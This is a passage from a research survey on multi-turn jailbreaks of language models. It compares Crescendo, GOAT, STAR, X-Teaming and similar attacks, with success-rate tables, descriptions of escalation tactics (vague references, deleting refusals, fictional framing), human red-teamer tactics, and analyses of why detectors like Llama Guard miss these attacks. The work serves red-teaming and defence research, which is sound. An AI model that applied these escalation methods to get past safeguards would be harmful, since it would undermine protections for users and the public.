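Russinovich and colleagues sent the same late message after different conversation histories, a comparison missing from the early experiments. They used a short attack on LLaMA-2 70B, an open model from Meta. They first asked about swearing in general, then about one swear word. In the third message, they asked for a paragraph using that word but referred to it only as "it".

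LLaMA-2 usually began a refusal with "I" and a compliant reply with "Sure", so the researchers read off the probability of each as the next word. This gave them a rate without having to sample many replies:

| Messages in the conversation | Compliance with the last message |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, but the third names the word | under 1% |

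The same third message went from 17.3% to 99.9% when the general question came first, but the full history didn't help at all when the last message named the word. The conversation made a vaguely worded request clear and acceptable to LLaMA-2, but didn't make the model more likely to swear in general.

In another test, the researchers cut the assistant's last reply down to its first sentence and restored the rest one sentence at a time. Compliance rose as they restored the text, except after a sentence that mentioned how controversial the word was. It still rose when they left out the most influential sentence, so the effect came from the reply as a whole.

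This is better evidence for an effect of the conversation than anything from the early chatbots, but it covers one mild task on one model. The first word of a reply is also a rough measure, because an assistant can begin with "Sure" and then write something tame.

Using the target's own replies also seems to matter in longer attacks. Russinovich and colleagues took the questions from successful attacks on other models and sent them unchanged to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The questions still worked to some extent on most tasks, but less often than questions written for each target, and their success rate on the hardest tasks fell to almost zero. Some of the questions referred to replies the new target had never given, so these results are a lower bound on how well the attack transfers.

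### Crescendo's results in 2024

Russinovich and colleagues, working by hand with up to four attempts per task, succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of ten tasks and seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and LLaMA-3 70B. Gemini's output filter caught the text in two of the 69, and the researchers confirmed those successes on a version without the filter.

Crescendomation used GPT-4 to write the messages. It had ten attempts at each of 50 tasks from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and each attempt was a separate conversation of up to ten exchanges. The table compares it with two single-message attacks. PAIR keeps rewriting a message until it works, and many-shot jailbreaking fills a message with about a hundred invented examples of harmful answers.

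| Attack | GPT-4, per attempt | GPT-4, at least one success in ten | Gemini Pro, per attempt | Gemini Pro, at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |

*Building Safe GenAI Applications* classifies PAIR as an "iterative" attack, one that makes many attempts but has no real dialogue history. Through repeated attempts alone, PAIR reached a 76% success rate against GPT-4.

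On 100 requests from HarmBench, a newer collection, the automated Crescendo attack succeeded in 63.2% of attempts on GPT-4, and at least once in ten attempts on 91 of the requests. If the requests had been equally hard, it would have succeeded at least once on practically all of them. The other nine were evidently much harder for the automated attack, although the researchers later succeeded on all nine by hand.

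Some tasks needed no escalation. In a separate test of 15 tasks on five models, at least one attempt succeeded in the first exchange for 13 of the 75 combinations of task and model. Most of these 13 involved misinformation on subjects like climate change, elections and vaccines. But the fastest successful attempt to get a sexually explicit story from Claude 3 took all ten exchanges, and no attempt succeeded for three combinations.

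GPT-4 also judged the replies. It sometimes recognized that a reply did what the attacker wanted but still marked it a failure because the content broke its safety rules. A second GPT-4 judge looked for such contradictions and reversed those verdicts. GPT-4 also sometimes refused to write the attacks. Perez and colleagues had neither problem because the red LM that talked with DPG had no refusal training.

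Russinovich and colleagues also scored the replies with Perspective API, the toxicity classifier used in the ToxicBot experiments. The highest scores for instructions on making a petrol bomb were 0.17 with GPT-3.5 and 0.15 with GPT-4, far below the 0.5 that Chen and colleagues required in 2023 to count an attack as successful.

### Human red teamers against stronger defences

In August 2024, Li and colleagues at Scale AI tested four defences that had performed well against automated single-message attacks. All four used eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. RR and CYGNET disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content, and RR's replies then turn to gibberish. LAT trains the model to behave safely while its internal activity is under attack. DERTA trains the model to stop partway through a harmful reply and refuse.

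The red teamers were professionals, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. They used an ordinary chat interface and couldn't edit the model's replies. A second person started from scratch if the first had only partly succeeded, and a third did so if a reviewer rejected the result. A final check with GPT-4o removed between 6% and 12% of the successes that the reviewers had accepted.

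The figures below are shares of 240 HarmBench requests. Everything the human team tried on a request counts as one attempt. For the automated attacks, a request counts as a success if any of six methods worked.

| Defence | Human red teamers | Any of six single-message attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' own test) |

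The gap is large, but the attacks differed in more than the number of exchanges. People ran the multi-turn attacks instead of programs, and they could spend half an hour on a request and vary how randomly the model sampled its replies. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison.

One of the six automated attacks was the zero-shot method that Perez and colleagues had used to generate single questions. It succeeded on 1.7% of requests against RR, 3.8% against LAT and 16.2% against DERTA, but these results don't show how well the red LM's dialogues would have worked against models trained to refuse.

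Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, after removing those with sensitive information. The red teamers gave each one a main tactic from a list of seven. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, give nearly all the counts, and the rest follow from the total:

| Main tactic | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Hiding the harmful content among symbols, synonyms or other material | 156 |
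| Asking directly | 146 |
| A series of steps that each look harmless | 109 |
| Giving the request a fictional, urgent or emotional setting | 68 |
| Supplying a particular input to force a particular output | 32 |
| Demanding a certain format or style | 23 |
| Having the model repeat or expand a harmful statement | 3 |

Only 109 of the 537 conversations, about a fifth, were built from harmless-looking steps and relied mainly on something like Crescendo. Others may have included some escalation, since red teamers could mix tactics. But red teamers asked directly more often than they escalated gradually, and the conversations are better evidence about persistent, skilled people than about gradual escalation.

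The red teamers' comments on the defences support the suspicion about refusals. A single gibberish reply from RR spoiled the rest of the conversation, and they had to go back to an earlier point or start over. LAT was also hard to persuade after one refusal and sometimes went on to refuse harmless questions. DERTA and CYGNET were easier to talk back into helping. One red teamer found that CYGNET discussed harmful material more readily once it had already done so "on its own terms". These are impressions from an optional survey, but they fit the idea that a model's replies tend to resemble its earlier ones, whether those were refusals or harmful answers.

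CYGNET also allows a rough test of ending bad dialogues early, as Perez and colleagues had advised. Its public chat site closes a conversation when CYGNET's detector fires, but the developer interface, which the red teamers used, lets the conversation continue. The red teamers got harmful answers to 169 requests before the detector fired and to 17 more only afterwards, so closing conversations would have prevented 17 of 186 successes, or 9%.

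### GOAT and the red LM

In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (October 2024), Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues at Meta tried to automate what such red teamers do. Of the later methods, GOAT is the most similar to the red LM. In both, a general language model plays the user, guided only by written instructions. It reads each reply and writes the next message.

GOAT's instructions are much more detailed. They give the attacker a specific harmful goal and describe seven known jailbreak techniques, such as fictional settings or telling the assistant not to use its usual words of refusal. Before each message, the attacker writes down what it observes in the last reply, how the conversation is progressing towards the goal and which technique to use next. The target receives only the message. The red LM had only the general goal of provoking a toxic reply, and it didn't plan.

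Meta trained the attacking model to be helpful whether or not a request was safe, which avoided the refusals that had hampered GPT-4 as an attacker. Conversations were limited to five exchanges to fit the smallest context window among the targets. On 100 requests from the JailbreakBench collection, GOAT got at least one unsafe reply in ten conversations for 97% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B and 88% with GPT-4 Turbo. Each request could draw up to 50 replies, and a single unsafe one counted as a success.

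GOAT did better than a version of Crescendo that used the same attacking model and the same limit of five exchanges. The short limit probably disadvantaged Crescendo, whose success was still rising in the later exchanges, as expected of a gradual attack. GOAT doesn't have to escalate gradually. Against Llama 3.1, its successful conversations mostly opened with a hypothetical scenario, and it switched techniques if the first didn't work.

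### Whether the early papers influenced the later ones

These papers cite little of the early work on chatbots. Crescendo's 36 references include none of the attacks on BlenderBot, DialoGPT or DPG. Russinovich and colleagues call jailbreaking "a relatively new topic" and trace it to prompts users had shared online and to research on attacks from 2023 onwards.

Li and colleagues cite Perez and colleagues for the zero-shot method and the general idea of using language models to write attacks, but not for the dialogues. They also cite Anthropic's large human red-teaming study of 2022. They don't cite Build it Break it Fix it, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, the learned attack by Yu and Sagae, or ToxicBot.

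GOAT has the clearest link to the early attacks, since Pavlova and colleagues name the red LM as an earlier multi-turn attacker and say that its effectiveness against modern models is unknown. They describe it as fine-tuned for multi-turn attacks, but Perez and colleagues trained it only for single questions and used prompts for the dialogues. GOAT cites none of the other early attacks, even though Meta, then called Facebook, had run several of them.

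Crescendo and the angry email both exploit the way a chatbot builds on its own earlier replies. Two groups most likely found this weakness independently, though a reference list can't rule out indirect influence, for example through people who moved between projects.

### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

Newer models resist the same attacks better, so the success rates from 2024 are now mostly out of date. In *MT-JailBench*, published in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo on 159 HarmBench requests, with a limit of ten messages to the target per request, and counted a success only if three automatic judges agreed. Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of requests with GPT-4o, released in 2024, and on 18.3% with GPT-5, released in 2025. They note that GPT-5's result may be partly due to OpenAI's separate safety classifiers, not only the model's own refusals.

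The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of model. Foot-In-The-Door, another attack that escalates in small steps, succeeded on 86.8% of requests with GPT-4o when it used its own judge and a larger budget. When all three judges had to agree, the same conversations counted as successes for only 17.6% of requests.

*CoFiBreak* (2026), from October, gives rates for more recent models. It introduces an attack of the same name, trained only against Llama 3.1 8B, and sends the resulting messages unchanged to other models. For HarmBench requests, the rates with one try and with ten are:

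| Target | Attack | One try | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Crescendo | 10.7% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CoFiBreak | 13.2% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | CoFiBreak | 10.7% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | CoFiBreak | 45.3% | 89.9% |

Crescendo's success rate on Claude Opus 4.6 was 10.7%, far below its 63.2% on GPT-4 two years earlier. Russinovich and colleagues found that Crescendo succeeded more often when it adapted to each target's replies, so the new attack's rates might also be higher if it could adapt.

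Ten tries still succeed on 40.9% of requests. If every request had the same 10.7% chance per try, the figure would be 68%, so Claude Opus 4.6 resists some requests almost completely and others only some of the time. Someone who wants one particular answer may therefore get it within a few tries or not at all.

Other benchmarks report higher rates. *MultiBreak* (May 2026) collects multi-turn attacks written with open models. It tested them on five targets, including GPT-4.1-mini and models from DeepSeek and Qwen. With ten tries, the attacks succeeded more than 88% of the time on each target according to one judge, and more than 78% according to another. With one try, their success rate on GPT-4.1-mini was more than 30 percentage points higher than that of the conversations Li and colleagues published. Those conversations were written in 2024 against particular defences, so the comparison is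 weak evidence of how well human attackers would do against GPT-4.1-mini today.

A "multi-turn" attack can also achieve a high success rate without relying on escalation. *PsychJail* (2026) describes an attacker that was allowed up to five exchanges per conversation and trained with a larger reward for earlier success. On each of its four targets, successful attacks took a median of one exchange and an average of between 1.20 and 1.37, so most were single-message jailbreaks.

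*EvalSafetyGap*, a June 2026 survey, does not compare published multi-turn success rates because the studies differ in their requests, limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. It recommends that researchers report, among other things, whether one harmful reply counts as a success or the attacker must complete a harmful task. Most of the early attacks used the first standard, counting any offensive reply, while Crescendo used the second.

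### Multi-turn tests in Anthropic's system cards

AI companies also test for gradual escalation. Anthropic reports multi-turn results in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests at release, and compares each model with its predecessors. In June 2026, it judged Claude Sonnet 5 comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6 on tests updated to reflect new attacks. Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns earlier about where a conversation was heading. This directly counters gradual escalation because it depends on the aim of the whole conversation, not just the latest message.

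In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 performed similarly to Opus 4.8, though its replies in conversations about reducing harm were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable. The extra detail could help attacks like Crescendo, which build on what the assistant has said. Opus 5 had fewer failures than its predecessor on a new set of multi-turn tests about elections.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share one model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two, dated September 1, reports that the model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several exchanges. Single-message and multi-turn safety can evidently change separately, so a company has to measure both.

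On Anthropic's chat site, written safety instructions improved how Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests in both kinds of test. DPG's written instructions came only at the start of a dialogue, whereas a defence called Self-Reminder attaches a reminder to every user message. When Russinovich and colleagues tried Self-Reminder on GPT-4 in 2024, it made some of the harder tasks more difficult for Crescendo but hardly affected others, such as election misinformation.

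### Detectors that read more than one message

Tests by Dinan and colleagues in 2019 had already shown that message-by-message checks were weak. The obvious remedy is to give the detector more of the conversation. Sheta and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in September 2026, using two existing single-message detectors.

The first, GradSafe, pairs a message with a word of agreement and calculates what changes to the model's parameters would make that agreement more likely. For harmful requests, these changes tend to point in a similar direction, so GradSafe scores a message by how closely its changes match that direction. The second, Llama Guard 3, is a language model trained to classify messages by type of harm.

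The detectors read only the user's messages, one at a time, three at a time or all together. Each score below is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attacks are the 537 human conversations and 149 successful runs of Crescendo, and the ordinary conversations come from WildChat, a collection of real chats.

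| Text the detector reads | GradSafe, human attacks | GradSafe, Crescendo | Llama Guard, human attacks | Llama Guard, Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message at a time | 0.81 | 0.50 | – | 0.14 |
| Three messages | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| All messages | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

GradSafe did worse when given more of the conversation. Sheta and colleagues think that the harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one. But the right amount of context evidently depends on the model. On a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, GradSafe did slightly better with the whole conversation (0.59) than with single messages (0.56), though it was close to guessing throughout.

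Llama Guard usually ranked Crescendo's messages as less suspicious than ordinary conversation, partly because real chats contain heated arguments, sensitive subjects and even some jailbreak attempts, while Crescendo's messages are calm and formal. If an operator accepted false alarms in 10% of ordinary conversations, GradSafe would catch about half of the human attacks at best, and Llama Guard would catch none of the successful Crescendo attacks.

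The test put Llama Guard at a disadvantage, because Llama Guard can also check an assistant's replies, which contain the harmful content in a Crescendo conversation. Russinovich and colleagues recommend filtering both sides of the conversation, as Xu and colleagues had done for BlenderBot, but expect misinformation to be difficult to filter even then.

Artificial test data can also make a detector look much better than it is. GradSafe scored 0.98 when it was given three messages at a time and tested against harmless conversations written by another language model. The threshold that worked best in that test flagged 9% of those conversations but 91% of real harmless ones.

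*PsychoPass* (2026) tries to predict which Crescendo attacks succeed, using the direction of the conversation instead of its content. It turns every message, including the assistant's replies, into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and measures the path from one point to the next. The data are 7,525 attacks on four open models, and 69.6% of the attacks succeeded.

The method first scored 0.991, nearly perfect on the scale used for GradSafe. But successful attacks stopped after 3.3 exchanges on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of eight, so the method had mostly learned to measure conversation length. When the researchers cut all conversations to six exchanges, the score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Some signal remained even after two exchanges, when a classifier that judged content did no better than guessing.

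That suggests the path of a conversation gives some early warning. But every conversation in the data was an attack, so the method learned to tell successful attacks from failed ones, not attackers from ordinary users. Even on this easier task, only about three in ten of its warnings at six exchanges were correct.

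## Does the conversation matter, or only the number of tries?

Each exchange in an attack like Crescendo gives the model another chance to write something harmful. A multi-turn attack could therefore succeed just because it includes more tries, or because the dialogue history changes how the model treats a request.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when the number of messages is equal. If only the number of tries matters, an attacker who can send ten messages should do as well with ten separate chats as with one conversation of ten exchanges. The last message of a successful conversation should work as often when sent alone, and the order of the earlier exchanges shouldn't matter. If the history matters, the single conversation should succeed more often, and its last message should work less often without the earlier exchanges.

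A conversation can also help the attacker, who can use each reply to write a better next message. PAIR gets this benefit without showing the target any dialogue history, because only the attacking model has the earlier tries in its context. An adaptive conversation could therefore succeed more often than sending the same message ten times, even if the history had no effect on the target.

### Comparisons that don't equalise the tries

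*AutoAdv* (2025) describes an automated attack that succeeded 86% of the time over five exchanges and 35% of the time with one message. It attributes the difference to gradual steering and a weakening of the target's defences over time. But at least one of five independent tries, each with a 35% chance, would succeed 88% of the time. Differences in difficulty between requests would lower that figure somewhat, but the jump from 35% to 86% is no evidence that the conversation history mattered.

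*MultiBreak* also finds that conversations beat single messages when each gets one attempt, but a whole conversation counts as one attempt, and a different attack method wrote the single messages. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) sets a fairer budget: PAIR may query the target up to five times, and the multi-turn attacks get up to five exchanges. Different attackers still write the messages, so either side could win because its messages are better written.

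Some multi-turn attackers barely use the conversation. The attacker in *PsychJail* usually succeeds in the first exchange, and on Llama 3.1 8B the next two exchanges added only 12.5 percentage points to its success rate.

### Asking again or working up to it

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared escalation with persistence. They used 100 requests from JailbreakBench and allowed up to ten exchanges per conversation. The persistent attacker repeated a refused request with small changes in wording, while Foot-In-The-Door started from safe, related topics and worked up to the request. Each request counts as one attempt, which succeeds if GPT-4o gives any reply at least four points out of five for harmfulness. The last column is a calculation from the repeated-tries formula, not a result from the paper:

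| Target | Asking once | Asking repeatedly in one chat | Foot-In-The-Door | Ten independent tries at the "asking once" rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | >99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Escalation did far better than repetition, and the researchers take this as evidence that how a conversation is organised matters, not only how long it is. The result is good evidence that repeating a request within one chat doesn't work. But the persistent attacker's tries were not independent, since ten of them added only two to six points. Perhaps the same few requests succeed every time and the others never do, or perhaps each refusal stays in the history and makes the next more likely, which would itself be an effect of the conversation.

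Ten fresh chats would have avoided those refusals. They might have done worse than the last column suggests, but nobody ran them, so we can't rule out that they would have matched Foot-In-The-Door. The judge is also a concern, because in MT-JailBench most of this attack's successes on GPT-4o disappeared when three judges had to agree.

A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the history. The researchers asked seven open models 50 harmful questions from AdvBench, each after a series of preparatory questions with known levels of harmfulness. The number of exchanges was the same in all three versions:

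| Target | Rising harmfulness | Mild questions only | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

The number of exchanges can't explain the difference between 96% and 24% for Vicuna, so something about the earlier questions must have affected the results, although mild questions worked just as well as increasingly harmful ones. In random order, a harsh question could come early and draw a refusal that spoiled the rest of the attack. With 50 questions, each figure has a margin of error of up to 14 points, so only Llama 3 shows a clear advantage for rising harmfulness over both alternatives. The preparatory questions were sampled at random, so the versions may have differed in content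 as well as order.

The spacing of the steps also had a large effect. The researchers tried seven schedules that reached the same level of harmfulness in four steps. The final success rate ranged from 20% to 96% on Llama 3 and from 10% to 100% on Qwen2. The best schedule for Llama 3 reached only 28% on Qwen2, so no way of escalating seems to be best for every model.

More tries evidently didn't make up for a bad schedule. On Llama 3, the schedule that succeeded 20% of the time used 625 exchanges in total, while the one that succeeded 96% of the time used 130. Failed attacks naturally run longer, so the extra exchanges didn't cause the failures.

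### What MT-JailBench finds when it varies the parts

MT-JailBench measures how much several attacks depend on a large budget. Zhang and colleagues ran each attack on 159 HarmBench requests, first with up to 50 messages to the target and its original settings, then with up to ten messages, three retries per step and no restarts. Everything within the limit counts as one attempt at a request, and each attack uses its own judge:

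| Attack | GPT-4o, up to 50 messages | GPT-4o, up to 10 | GPT-5, up to 50 | GPT-5, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 56.6% | 31.8% |

More than half of ActorBreaker's success depended on the larger budget, which it uses to start again with a different approach. Without the larger budget, X-Teaming, in which several language models plan and revise the attack, also lost much of its success, while Crescendo lost none. These results fit the view that some multi-turn attacks owe much of their success to extra tries, but extra tries don't explain Crescendo's success.

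The researchers then replaced one component of Crescendo at a time with its counterpart from another attack, keeping the budget, targets and judges the same. Success fell substantially when they replaced the method for writing messages. Changing how the attacker revised failed messages, or how it decided whether to retry or move on, made a smaller difference. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the previous replies, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be why the two did best under equal conditions.

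Adapting to replies also helped in another test that fixed the number of tries. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues built three versions of X-Teaming with the same limit of seven exchanges and the same number of retries. On GPT-4o, the version with a fixed plan succeeded on 54% of requests. The version that chose among several plans by their scores succeeded on 64%, and the version in which a language model reasoned about the whole conversation succeeded on 82%. The three versions ranked in the same order on three other targets. These results show that a better attacker succeeds more often, but they don't show whether the conversation history itself made the target more likely to comply.

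MT-JailBench also tests resampling, but of whole conversations. It compares running Crescendo's single strategy up to 15 times, with fairly random wording, with X-Teaming's method of using a new strategy for each run. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming improved more slowly but ended at about the same success rate, so repeating one good strategy worked about as well as inventing new ones.

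An attack that combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's way of revising and retrying beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. On GPT-5 it succeeded on 38.7% of requests, compared with 25.2% for Crescendo and 32.7% for X-Teaming. Plain Crescendo did best on the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

MT-JailBench can show which conversations work best for a given number of messages. But because all its attacks are multi-turn, it can't show whether the same number of separate messages would have worked as well.

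### Replaying only the end of an attack

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested how much of a successful conversation an attacker needs to reproduce its result. They sent only the attacker's last few messages, unchanged, in a new chat and let the target write new replies. They looked for the shortest ending that produced a result about as harmful as the original. The attacks had at most five exchanges and came from X-Teaming and from TROJail, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

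On average, about half the messages in an attack were enough. In two-exchange attacks, the averages imply that the final message alone was enough in about 54% of cases for X-Teaming and 64% for TROJail. In those cases, the conversation history apparently contributed little.

For longer attacks, the average is harder to interpret. In 111 successful X-Teaming attacks of five exchanges, the shortest ending that still worked when replayed averaged 2.6 messages. That could mean that most attacks needed two or three messages, or that 61% needed only the last message and 39% needed all five. The method may also underestimate the length needed, because it replays several endings of different lengths for each attack and a short one can succeed by luck.

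Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker may still have needed the removed exchanges to find the later messages. In that case the conversation helped the attacker search, even though the target didn't need those exchanges in its context.

A further experiment suggests that some conversation history can hinder an attack. The researchers gave failed attacks on 159 HarmBench requests another five exchanges. Some continued from the full conversation, some returned to its most successful point and kept all the history before it, and some returned to that point with only the shortest history that reproduced it. On GPT-5.6 Luna, X-Teaming's success rate rose from 13.8% to 22.0%, 25.1% and 33.9% respectively. The shortest history worked best for both attacks tested and on all six targets.

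The number of tries alone doesn't predict this result, since all three versions had the same number of further exchanges. But finding the shortest history also takes replays, so the total budgets may not have been equal. The result also doesn't favour a slow build-up, because an attacker sometimes does better by discarding much of the conversation.

### The same request after a different history

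The most direct way to answer the claim that only the number of tries matters is to keep the final request fixed and change the conversation before it. In Crescendo's test on LLaMA-2, the same vague message was far more effective when it followed an earlier question, but the test covered only one mild task about swearing.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, ran a broader set of tests with STAR, a multi-turn attack. STAR rewords the request more gently and gives the target a professional role that makes the request look legitimate. It then asks follow-up questions for up to seven exchanges. When the target refuses, STAR replaces the refusal in the history with a harmless substitute.

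The researchers changed the conversation history but kept the final request the same. Compliance fell substantially when they shuffled the earlier parts of the conversation, and also fell when they removed some of them. Inserting a refusal lowered compliance at every position, especially late in the conversation or in place of the opening. This is strong evidence that order and the model's apparent earlier behaviour can matter. It also supports the suspicion that Crescendo benefits from deleting refusals.

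Keeping the last two parts of the conversation worked less well than keeping only the last, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of accumulation. The researchers suspect that the middle of a conversation becomes a distraction when the beginning is missing. This resembles what Wei and colleagues found when they continued failed attacks.

But much of STAR's success did not depend on history. The full attack succeeded on 94% of 100 JailbreakBench requests with Llama 3 8B. When the researchers removed the dialogue history and sent repeated single messages, success fell by about a quarter, to around 70%. This was the largest drop from removing any one component, and the paper concludes that isolated prompts can't explain the failures. Still, a request with gentle wording and a suitable role was usually enough when tried several times, so isolated prompts seem to explain most of the failures.

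Measurements inside the model support the same conclusion. In Llama 3 8B, the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals had a strength of 2.35 for the plain harmful request. It fell to 0.13 after STAR's first exchange, 0.08 after the second and about zero after the third. Almost all of the drop came with the first exchange, before much conversation history had built up.

### Putting the whole conversation into one message

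If the separate exchanges are essential, an attack should fail when the attacker sends all the messages at once. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Shot is Enough*, using the 537 successful human jailbreak conversations published by Scale AI. They left out the model's replies and combined the user's messages in three formats: a bulleted list, a numbered list and a list inside a short computer program. GPT-4o scored the replies for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.25 counted as a success. In the table, each conversation or combined message is one attempt, except in the last column, which takes the best result from three.

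| Target | Original conversation | Bullets | Numbers | Program | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |

Ha and colleagues emphasise that single messages beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. That figure comes from the last column, which gives the single messages three tries and the conversations only one. In the fair comparisons, the single messages did better six times and worse six times. The losses were small by this measure, but the single messages were clearly less likely to get the maximum harmfulness score from GPT-4o mini (16% to 23%, compared with 32% for the conversations).

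The comparison has other limitations. The red teamers wrote the conversations for different targets, which may have put the multi-turn versions at a disadvantage. The judge also scored only the last reply in each conversation, whereas a reply to a combined message covers all the questions and so has more chances to include something harmful. Even so, the combined messages worked often enough to show that many of these attacks don't need separate exchanges or the model's intermediate replies.

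Ha and colleagues' results do not show that context is unimportant, because a combined message gives the model most of the same text as the conversation. An early question that makes a later one look innocent can have the same effect when both are listed in one message. Testing whether the early question matters would require removing it, and Ha and colleagues kept it.

Combining the messages into one doesn't control for the number of tries either, because the combined message still reflects what the red teamers learned while searching for the original attack. Some tactics also became less effective in the new format. For example, telling a model to continue from its refusal works poorly when it hasn't refused yet.

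### The experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would start with the final messages of many multi-turn attacks and sample new replies to each after several different histories. Success with the original history is the baseline:

| History before the same final message | What a lower success rate would show |
|---|---|
| None | The history helped the attack |
| Harmless chat of the same length | The content of the history mattered, not just its length |
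| The same exchanges in random order | Their order or coherence mattered |
| The same user messages with another model's replies | The target's own replies mattered |
| The whole conversation joined into one user message | Separate exchanges mattered |

The baseline needs new samples too, because some of the original successes were luck. Detecting the difference between a 10% and a 20% success rate four times out of five takes about 200 replies for each history. The requests should also vary widely, because even hundreds of replies to one request are weak evidence about other requests.

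If the final message refers to something only as "it", a test without the history also needs a version that names the thing. Otherwise the message may fail simply because it doesn't specify what the user wants. Both versions matter because, in Crescendo's LLaMA-2 test, the history helped only the message that didn't name the swear word.

A separate test should compare three attackers that use the same attacking model, judge and number of messages. The first sends one good message repeatedly, each time in a fresh chat. The second also uses fresh chats but rewrites the message after reading each reply. The third holds a conversation. If rewriting beats repetition, the attacker gains from feedback. If the conversation beats rewriting in fresh chats, the target's access to the history also helps the attacker.

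Existing work has tried most parts of the comparison needed to answer this question. Chain of Attack even makes a rough version of it while it runs. According to Zhang and colleagues, it generates an extra reply without the earlier conversation and moves on only if the reply with history is closer to the harmful goal than both the extra reply and the previous one. But it uses only one reply of each kind and measures similarity to the goal instead of harm.

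Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested three open models under four of the necessary conditions: the full history, no history, harmless filler and the whole conversation in one message. They measured how clearly the models' internal activity separated harmful conversations from harmless ones, not how often attacks succeeded. The separation was generally clearest with the full history, so the accumulated conversation did affect the models' internal activity.

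STAR comes closest to measuring the effect of order and refusals, and Crescendo's LLaMA-2 test has the cleanest control. Neither compares a multi-turn attack with an equal number of adaptive tries, each in a fresh conversation. Together they strongly suggest that conversation history sometimes matters, but they don't show how much of a typical attack's success depends on it.

The same experiment would work on the early chatbots, with offensive replies in place of harmful answers. Bot-Adversarial Dialogue could supply histories for BlenderBot and DialoGPT. For ToxicBot, testing the message before each toxic reply would replace the 82% figure. For Gopher, testing the red LM's late messages would show whether the rate rose because the messages got harsher or because of the history. A null result for BlenderBot would be weak evidence about models with longer context windows.

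## What refusal training changed

DialoGPT was trained on Reddit, where people often answer hostility with hostility, so when a hostile user provoked it into an insult, it was doing what it had learned. A jailbroken assistant does something its developers specifically trained it not to do. The early and later attacks may therefore have little in common beyond using several messages.

This objection is hard to answer for DialoGPT. It is weaker for the BlenderBot that had learned canned replies and for Gopher with its prompted refusals, because attackers had to overcome at least some resistance. But comparing different models from different years can't show how much refusal training matters. Showing that would require running the same attack on the same language model with and without the training.

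### The same attack with and without refusal training

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) ran roughly this comparison at Anthropic in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on a chat assistant. They were told to get it to say obnoxious, offensive or harmful things over about four exchanges, while keeping to one topic and avoiding obvious profanity. The design resembles the one Xu and colleagues had used on BlenderBot, which Ganguli and colleagues name as one of the closest to their own.

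The assistant came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and four versions:

- The plain model had one sample conversation in its prompt, just to get it to chat.
- The prompted model had 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, much like DPG's prompt.
- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies each time. A second model, which predicted how harmful people would find a reply, picked the two least harmful.
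- The RLHF model had been through reinforcement learning that rewarded replies the second model scored well.

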